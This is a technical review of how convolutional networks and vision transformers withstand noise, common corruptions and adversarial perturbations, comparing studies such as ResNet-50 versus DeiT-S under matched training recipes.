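# Robustness of neural networks to out-of-distribution perturbations across architectures

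## Perturbations, architectures and image frequencies

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Since the early 2010s, the best classifiers have been neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants (the weights) used in these steps. Much of the research on these networks uses ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take each photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

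A network can score well on new photographs from the same source as its training data and still fail when those photographs change in a way the training data did not contain. Such a change is an out-of-distribution perturbation if the correct label stays the same. Networks with different architectures, or arrangements of their computations, fail on different perturbations. The reason is hard to identify because two published networks rarely differ in architecture alone. They usually also differ in training recipe: the data, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images), the optimizer that adjusts the weights, and the schedule.

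### Noise, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. It adds an independent random number, usually from a Gaussian distribution, to each of the 150,528 values. Common corruptions imitate effects seen in real photographs, such as blur from a moving camera, fog, or JPEG compression artefacts. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for one network and one image by searching for a small change that makes the network mislabel the image.

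Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish average-case robustness to corruptions from worst-case robustness to adversarial perturbations. Corruption robustness is a network's expected accuracy when corruptions occur at random, roughly as often as they do in the real world. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change chosen for that network. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. For example, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

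A perturbation that people can barely see can still push an image measurably out of distribution. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and so assigns a likelihood to a whole image. The model was trained on the clean images of CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes). Altering test images by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 colour scale, about 3%, systematically lowered their likelihoods. The pixels of a photograph follow fine statistical regularities that the eye ignores, and a faint perturbation breaks them. Much cruder statistics also detect the change. *FeatureLens* (2025) separates adversarial from clean images with small classifiers that use 51 summary numbers per image, and those describing frequencies and brightness gradients contribute most to the separation.

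Song and colleagues went further, proposing that networks fail on adversarial images mainly because such images are improbable. That seems too strong, because their own random perturbations also lowered the likelihood, without comparable damage to accuracy. Based on this idea, they built a defence that nudges each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed that images can still fool the classifier after this step, using a stronger attack to cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%.

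*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) gives a geometric account that gets closer to the mechanism. Natural images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but estimates of how many independent directions the images vary in locally run from 9 to about 32. The thin region they occupy is called the manifold. A change along the manifold that turns a 5 into a 3 for the network does so for people as well, but a change that leads off it can alter the network's answer without altering a person's, because the network was not trained on images there. In the paper's analysis, each neuron's weights split into a part that responds to the real signal and a part that points off the manifold. During ordinary training the second part only acts like an added constant, but an attacker can exploit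 it by moving the input off the manifold. For a two-layer network and idealised clusters of data, the paper proves that the change per input value needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero as the gap between the number of input values and the dimension of the manifold grows.

Random noise also moves inputs off the manifold. The manifold has 32 intrinsic directions out of 3,072, so about 99% of a random perturbation's squared length lies off it. A perturbation that leaves the manifold therefore does harm only if it also lines up with the weights.

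### Budgets, and why random changes do so little

To compare perturbations one needs a measure of size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and it means nothing until someone names the norm. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on:

- the l∞ norm is the largest single |δᵢ|, so a budget of 4/255 lets every colour value move by up to 4 steps of the 0–255 scale;
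- the l2 norm is the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so a perturbation may spend its budget on many tiny changes or a few big ones.

Moving all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of about 6.1. Switching 37 values from zero to full brightness gives about the same l2 norm, but this change is easy to see and exceeds the l∞ limit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the power of worst-case changes with the simplest possible model. Let the output be a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and let each input move by at most ε. The most damaging choice moves every input by exactly ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight (or all the opposite way, to lower the output). Every term then pushes the same way, and the output moves by

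ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which is ε times the l1 norm of the weights.

If n = 150,528 and the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so the worst-case perturbation moves the output by about 120,000 εσ. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the terms mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by ε times the l2 norm of the weights, which is about εσ√n, or 388 εσ. The ratio of the worst-case movement to the typical random one is √(2n/π), or about 310.

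A worst-case change of a single step, 1/255, changes this model's output as much as random signs of size 310/255 typically would, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This ratio of 310 grows with the square root of the number of inputs, n, and is only 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. Under an l2 budget, the ratio between the worst direction and a typical random one is similar, at √n, or 388 for this model.

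Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. They trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with a one-step method based on a linear approximation. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. A network trained with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% wrong, because random noise almost never points in the directions that cause these errors. Training on the attacks themselves reduced the error to 17.9%.

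### Attacks and adversarial training

For a real network the attacker follows the gradient, the list of numbers that tells how the loss (the training penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

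xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget. For the l∞ norm that is easy: clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The name says descent, but the attack climbs the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They also found successful perturbations that pointed against the original image's gradient, so a linear approximation of the loss, though useful, is incomplete.

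PGD can still fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. The network then appears robust, but dividing its output scores by a constant can restore the gradient without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, querying it up to 5,000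 times per image. On more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the budget. It is always an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack can lower it but not raise it. Figures from PGD alone, which are common in papers from before 2020, are therefore somewhat suspect.

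The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights and updates the weights on the result. It then discards the perturbations, because the updated network will have different weak spots. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and only partly protects the network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. But of the five defences that Uesato and colleagues attacked, adversarial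 training was the only one whose accuracy they did not reduce below 10%.

### The standard test sets

Three altered or filtered versions of ImageNet serve as common tests for everything that is not an attack.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. A network's score on one corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions, times 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, scores 76.7, but it also makes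 far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions add, ResNet-50's advantage disappeared. The choice of corruptions also matters. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that the set has no occlusion, translation or rotation.

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs rather than perturbed images, despite its paper's title, *Natural Adversarial Examples*. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. They ended up with 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The full set has 7,500 images, on which they estimated human accuracy at about 90%. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, scored around 2%, so the difficulty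 is not limited to ResNet-50. Still, rankings on ImageNet-A that include ResNet-50 are biased against it, because the images were chosen for its errors.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but brushwork that carries no information about the class replaces the local texture (fur, feathers, brickwork). A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet has the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylized ones. To check that the original texture was gone, they also trained a network whose outputs each depend on a patch of at most 9 × 9 pixels. It reached 70.0% on ImageNet when trained on ordinary images, and 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet when trained on stylized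 ones.

The same paper also uses a smaller set of cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which are easy to confuse with Stylized-ImageNet. A stylized image has one defensible answer, while a cue-conflict image has two and is used to test which one an observer picks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran all three test sets on the same pair of networks. They describe Stylized-ImageNet in terms of cue conflict, but it measures accuracy when texture is misleading.

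### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the usual example. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 weights. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. It then moves two pixels along and repeats this with the same weights. This produces 64 maps, each a 112 × 112 grid of numbers showing where one pattern occurs in the image. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and halves the maps' width and height again, to 56 × 56.

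Sixteen blocks then apply more filters, each 3 × 3 or smaller. Across these blocks, the maps shrink in stages from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 pixels a side, while their number grows to 2,048. Between the filters, a nonlinear function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every block adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train. At the end, the network averages each map to one number, and a last layer turns these 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores.

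This design builds in two assumptions about images. The first is locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) defines as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. A filter in the first layer covers only 7 × 7 pixels, so the network can combine information from distant parts of the image only many layers later. The second is translation equivariance. The weights are the same everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the maps (roughly, given the two-pixel steps), and a whisker detector works in any corner without the network having to learn this from training images.

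The vision transformer does without most of it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, the standard architecture for text, and changed as little as they could:

1. Cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 of them, with 768 numbers each.
2. Multiply each patch by one learned matrix to get a vector, and add a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. Put one extra vector, the class token, at the front.
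3. In each layer, let the vectors exchange information through self-attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key sets how much of the other's value flows into the first.
4. Pass each vector separately through a small two-layer network, and add the result to what was there before.
5. After 12 such layers (in the "Base" size), read the label off the class token.

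In step 3, any patch can use information from any other from the first layer on, and the mixing proportions depend on the image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same fixed weights to every image. The structure still assumes a little, namely that pixels within a patch belong together and that every patch should get the same treatment. The position vectors start out with no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from examples, which takes more data. Trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, these networks scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. The deficit disappeared with 14 to 300 million training images. DeiT, a later variant, needs only ImageNet with heavy augmentation.

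In both designs, the intermediate numbers encode features, which are properties of the input that the network uses to make its prediction. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some solutions over others during training, and convolutional networks and transformers no longer differ cleanly in this respect. Swin, a transformer, restricts attention to local windows. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, modified a convolutional network, ResNet-50, step by step to resemble Swin. The result, ConvNeXt, uses 4 × 4 input patches, 7 × 7 filters and fewer nonlinear functions, but no attention. Before changing the structure, they retrained the plain ResNet-50 with a transformer's recipe, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The structural changes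 then raised it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for the Swin model of similar size. About half of the gain over the original ResNet-50 therefore came from the training recipe. These accuracies are for clean images, but comparing the robustness of a 2015 network trained with a 2015 recipe to that of a 2021 transformer would also mix the effects of training and architecture.

### The Fourier transform of an image

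Norms measure how large a perturbation is. They are blind to its pattern, and for that the standard tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel x with M × N pixels, in the notation of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*,

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

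where i is the square root of −1. Each pair (u, v) stands for one wave, with u cycles along one side of the image and v along the other. F(u, v) is a complex number. Its absolute value, the amplitude, gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and returns the image exactly.

Take a smooth gradient, 224 pixels wide, that brightens evenly from left to right. Apart from the overall brightness at (0, 0), about 61% of its variance sits in the wave with a single cycle across the image, and another 15% in the wave with two. The amplitudes keep falling from there; at the highest frequency, 112 cycles, the amplitude is about 1/71 of the first. (It is not zero because the transform treats the image as if it repeated, and where the bright right edge meets the dark left edge there is a jump.)

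A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is the opposite extreme. Its transform has exactly two nonzero entries, one for the average brightness and one for the wave with 112 cycles in both directions, the highest frequency a grid of this size can hold. Swapping the black and white squares changes every pixel, but it leaves all amplitudes the same and only shifts the phase of that wave by half a cycle.

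Once an image is in this form, one can remove a range of frequencies or add to it. A low-pass filter, for instance, blurs the image by setting every entry beyond a chosen distance from zero frequency to zero and then transforming back. Researchers often measure the width of these ranges in octaves, or doublings of frequency, so 8 to 16 cycles and 16 to 32 cycles count as equally wide.

Two perturbations can have the same l∞ and l2 norms but very different frequencies. For example, one might brighten and darken alternate pixels by 4/255 in a faint checkerboard, while the other darkens the left half of the image by 4/255 and brightens the right half by the same amount. The first lies entirely at the highest frequency, while the second has about 81% of its variance at one cycle per image. Gaussian noise of the same l2 norm would spread evenly, on average, over all frequencies. Two networks with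 the same robust accuracy at the same budget may therefore be failing on quite different patterns.

The discussion above concerns image frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Function frequency is a separate concept that describes how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a target first, refers to function frequency.

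## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S under the same training

The first robustness comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers used networks that other groups had already trained. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked twenty published networks with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. At a perturbation size of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, the transformer ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and a variant of ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. The best convolutional network, SEResNet50, kept 21.6%. At ε = 0.01, every network's accuracy was at or near zero.

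ViT-S/16 and the ResNet differ in much besides attention. The transformer had 49 million weights and had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. The ResNet had 25 million weights and trained only on the usual 1.28 million. Other results in the same study suggest how much the training can matter. The larger ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% in its usual published form, but 59.8% when its makers had trained it on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. That is a difference of 20 points within one architecture. Swin-S, which also uses attention, kept only 7.9%, less than the ResNet. (Under a 40-step PGD attack Swin-S had looked better than the ResNet, 40.0% against 28.2%, so the weaker attack gets their order wrong.)

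Shao and colleagues defended the use of published networks. They argued that it is fairer to take each network as its designers tuned it, because a single training recipe may suit one architecture better than another.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers of 86 to 632 million weights with ResNets of 23 to 965 million. Both families had versions pre-trained on the same three datasets. On ImageNet-C, transformers pre-trained on ImageNet alone were less robust than ResNets of comparable size. Most transformers improved with ImageNet-21k, and with 300 million images they beat the ResNets on most corruptions. Against adversarial perturbations of a single colour step, the transformers already looked more robust than the ResNets with ImageNet alone.

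They also tested each model on perturbations computed for the other. Those computed for ViT-B/16 lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and those computed for the ResNet lowered the transformer's by 0.4. At this tiny perturbation budget, the two architectures are largely vulnerable to different perturbations.

Bai and colleagues objected that both studies had compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers that were trained differently. The objection is fair to Shao and colleagues but only partly fair to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who had included large ResNets and matched the pre-training data.

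### The matched pair under attack

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and the networks reached almost the same accuracy on clean images, 76.9% and 76.8%. This similarity makes the comparison fairer, because a more accurate network usually does better on altered images too.

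The training recipes still differed. ResNet-50's traditional recipe used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW (an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately), a smoothly falling learning rate and three strong augmentations. RandAugment applies random distortions such as shearing, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Because DeiT-S overfits without such augmentation, Bai and colleagues began with each network's customary recipe, cut to the same length, and then moved components from one recipe to the other.

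Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S had 22.1% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001. The gap was about 4 points, compared with 35 between the published networks. Both networks scored 0% at the standard budget of 4/255, which is about sixteen times larger.

Adversarial training at 4/255 reopened the gap between the two models. Bai and colleagues used one PGD step per training image to save computation. At first DeiT-S failed to learn, reaching only about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack, because augmentation and attack together made the training images too hard. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised that accuracy to about 44%. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S then scored 35.5% and ResNet-50 26.4%.

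To see whether the recipe explained these 9 points, they tried to swap recipes. AdamW made the adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapse, and the strong augmentations made it unstable. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet recipe, but its accuracy against 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

The change that closed the gap was to the activation function, the nonlinear function between layers. ResNet-50 uses ReLU and DeiT-S uses GELU:

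ReLU(x) = max(0, x)  and  GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For large inputs the two nearly agree. The difference is around zero, where the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly and passes through 0.5. Adversarial training depends on these slopes, because the gradient that constructs each training attack is a product of them. With ReLU, a small change to the image can switch a neuron on or off and abruptly change the gradient, so the direction computed at the original image may be a poor guide even a short distance away. Bai and colleagues took the idea of a smooth activation from earlier work on adversarial training.

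| Network after adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

An activation function is part of the network and stays in it after training, so it belongs to the architecture, although Bai and colleagues described this change as a convolutional network adopting the transformer's training recipe. Architecture therefore made a difference of 9 points here, through a component unrelated to attention or convolution. The final tie shows that a convolutional network of this size can match this transformer on the same data and the same number of epochs. The training recipes still differed, since ResNet-50 used SGD and light augmentation while DeiT-S used AdamW and strong augmentation.

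It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the one-step training attack. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 against three-step PGD at the same budget, and it scored 34.1% under AutoAttack. An older robust ResNet-50 from another group scored 36.9% in their tests. These figures come from 1,000 images and different training recipes, so they are only roughly comparable with those of Bai and colleagues. Still, they suggest that GELU is one of several ways to get a ResNet-50 to about 35%.

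### Texture patches and augmentation

Bai and colleagues also tested the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes four patches from a dictionary of textures onto the image, covering at most 10% of its area, and optimizes them to make the network err. Without adversarial training, accuracy under this attack was 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S.

Augmentation accounts for all of DeiT-S's 28-point lead over ResNet-50, which has equal clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with different augmentations, and its accuracy under four patches was 24.3% with RandAugment, 31.5% with MixUp, and 49.1% with CutMix. The best combination, RandAugment with CutMix, reached 52.4% and passed DeiT-S. Under ten patches, a ResNet-50 still led DeiT-S, by 34.5% to 28.9%.

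The 52.4% figure slightly overstates how well ResNet-50 compares with DeiT-S, because it is the best result from seven augmentation settings, while DeiT-S had only one. When ResNet-50 was trained with all three augmentations, as DeiT-S was, it scored 48.6%, and the two models were practically tied.

CutMix helps most because it trains the network on thousands of images in which a rectangle of foreign texture covers part of the object. A network that relies on one small region to predict the label will often misclassify these images, and the patch attack exploits the same weakness. Training on CutMix images makes the attack less far out of distribution for ResNet-50, and would do so for any architecture.

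### Where DeiT-S kept its lead

Changing the training recipe did not bring ResNet-50 up to DeiT-S's level on the three altered or filtered test sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives mean corruption error (lower is better).

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
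| ResNet-50, recipe of DeiT-S | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, own recipe | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |

The second and fourth rows are the strictest comparison in the study because both models used the same data, training length, optimizer, and augmentation. Bai and colleagues suspected that this recipe over-regularized ResNet-50, so they searched for a better one. A smoothly falling learning rate helped slightly, AdamW hurt, and RandAugment with MixUp helped most. The third row shows the result of this search.

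They concluded that the training recipe is not the main cause of the gap, but their own numbers are less clear-cut. On ImageNet-C, the DeiT-S recipe removes 2.3 points of the original 9.9-point gap, and the best recipe removes 5.6. Architecture therefore accounts for between 43% and 77% of that gap, depending on which recipe one considers fair to ResNet-50. The best recipe also removes 2.5 of 4.7 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 3.1 of 9.0 on ImageNet-A.

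The ImageNet-A column is less reliable for this comparison than the others because that set is biased against ResNet-50. ResNet-101, trained for 300 epochs, is about as accurate as DeiT-S on clean images and trails it by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A. It still trails by about 3 points on the other two sets, although it has twice as many weights.

Two further experiments led Bai and colleagues to attribute the transformer's robustness to its "self-attention-like architectures". The first used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had a corruption error of 54.2, worse than its teacher's 48.0, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, better than its teacher's 55.6. Robustness seemed to depend on the student's architecture rather than the teacher's knowledge. The second experiment fed the output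 of a ResNet-18 stage into a small DeiT, making a hybrid with about 21 million weights. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but scored lower than the pure transformer.

Both experiments suggest that the difference in robustness comes from the architecture, but neither isolates the effect of attention. A transformer also cuts the image into large patches and has fewer activation and normalization layers than a ResNet (normalization layers rescale the values passing through them). The hybrid added a whole stack of transformer blocks, so it didn't test attention separately from the rest of the block.

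### Convolutional networks with the transformer's other parts

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested the attention explanation directly in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. They trained all networks of this size with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe and matched them by computation per image. They started from ResNets with depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter works on a single feature map. One such network nearly matched DeiT-S in accuracy on clean images (79.7% against 79.8%) but was much weaker on ImageNet-C, with an error of 50.1 against 42.8.

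They then borrowed parts from the transformer, leaving attention out:

- **Patches.** They replaced the first layers of the ResNet with one layer that cuts the image into patches which do not overlap. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels did not help. Patches of 16 × 16, the size DeiT-S uses, lowered the corruption error from 50.1 to 44.3 and raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, at a cost of 1.2 points on clean images.
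- **Larger filters.** They widened the 3 × 3 filters in steps up to 13 × 13. Accuracy and robustness generally rose, with little further gain at the largest sizes.
- **Fewer layers of other kinds.** They kept one activation and one normalization layer per block instead of three each. The right position mattered a great deal: in some blocks, keeping the wrong activation cost more than 10 points of clean accuracy.

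With all three changes, this network had a corruption error of 42.3 and scored 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, against 42.8 and 16.2% for DeiT-S. The best version, which arranges the layers of each block differently, reached 40.9 and 20.2%. It also beat DeiT-S on a set of sketches and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

The patches alone closed about four fifths of the gap on ImageNet-C. The study doesn't explain why they help with corruptions, and the reason isn't obvious. Even a single component can help with one perturbation and do little for another. A front end of four small convolutions, which other researchers had recommended for its clean accuracy, gave almost the same result as the patches on Stylized-ImageNet (16.2%) but only 48.4 on ImageNet-C.

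This is the best-controlled experiment of the group, and it shows that attention is not necessary for the level of robustness DeiT-S reaches on these test sets. Attention may still contribute to the robustness of DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues chose among many designs by their scores on the same test sets, while DeiT-S was not selected this way, so the narrow win on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of greater robustness. They did not test on ImageNet-A or adversarial perturbations.

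### Each network with its own recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, rejected the idea of a shared training recipe. Bai and colleagues had shortened the training and dropped some of the augmentations, which harms the transformer. DeiT-S reaches 76.8% accuracy on clean images after 100 epochs and 79.9% after 300. Someone choosing a network for use would have no reason to weaken it this way. Pinto and colleagues therefore used published versions of four families and kept their original training recipes. Two families were convolutional (ConvNeXt and BiT, a line of large ResNets) and two were transformers (ViT and Swin), all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k unless they noted otherwise.

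ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the most natural pair to compare, with 196 and 195 million weights. Swin-L led on ImageNet-A by 59.5% to 58.2%, while ConvNeXt-L led on ImageNet-R by 64.6% to 64.2% and on sketches by 50.1% to 48.9%. The older ViT-L/16, with 304 million weights, trailed both on all three. Scores varied far more within each family than between the best members of each, and the paper concluded that there is "no clear winner".

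They also tested which feature the networks learn when an easy one and a harder one both give the answer. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that the digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, and fine-tuned each network to tell the two combinations apart. Then they replaced either the digit or the photograph at random. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 100% when the photographs were random, but fell to around 50%, which is chance, when the digits were. Both the convolutional networks and the transformers had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle. Attention lets a network use the whole image, but the digit alone was enough for the training task.

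The comparison by Pinto and colleagues is useful for a practical question, but it can't isolate the effect of architecture. If ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L tie, a difference in architecture may have cancelled a difference in recipe. Details other than architecture and recipe can also matter. In an appendix, a different way of preparing the input images raised the smallest BiT network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11.0% to 26.9%. Their main comparison also leaves out common corruptions and adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues tested corruptions and found that, among networks trained normally on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B's corruption error was 7.6 points lower than Swin-B's.

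Training both models with the same recipe has a weakness, because recipe and architecture interact. In the failed swaps of Bai and colleagues, AdamW hurt ResNet-50 and SGD hurt DeiT-S. The measured effect of architecture therefore depends on the recipe, and no recipe is neutral. A convincing claim for an architecture would have to hold under several recipes, including the best one for each model.

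### Large adversarially trained networks

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are small by later standards. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained much larger networks on ImageNet, using three-step PGD at 4/255, and attacked them with AutoAttack at the same budget. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 validation images:

| Size | ViT | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 43.7% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| Base | 49.7% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
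| Large | – | 60.1% | 62.3% |

(The small ViT has about 22 million weights, less than half as many as the other two small networks.)

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are nearly the same size (198 and 197 million weights), and Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000. Swin leads at every size, so the lead may well be real, but it is small compared with the gap between the two transformers. At the Base size, Swin beats ViT by 7.6 points and ConvNeXt by 0.5. Whether a network uses attention is therefore a poor predictor of its robust accuracy here. Liu and colleagues credit patches, large filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers, which ConvNeXt shares with transformers and which Wang and colleagues had tested on corruptions.

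ResNet-101 scored 42.2% in the same tests, but Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the models were not trained the same way. ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, while ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were each trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

The training recipe matters at this scale too. Without any of the extra training techniques, Swin-S had a robust accuracy of 48.7%. RandAugment raised it to 49.7%, and MixUp to 54.9%. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and averaging the weights during training brought it to 55.6%. The total gain of 6.9 points is three times the gap between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k barely changed the final result for Swin-B, while starting from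 the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, lowered ViT-B's result by 6.9 points.

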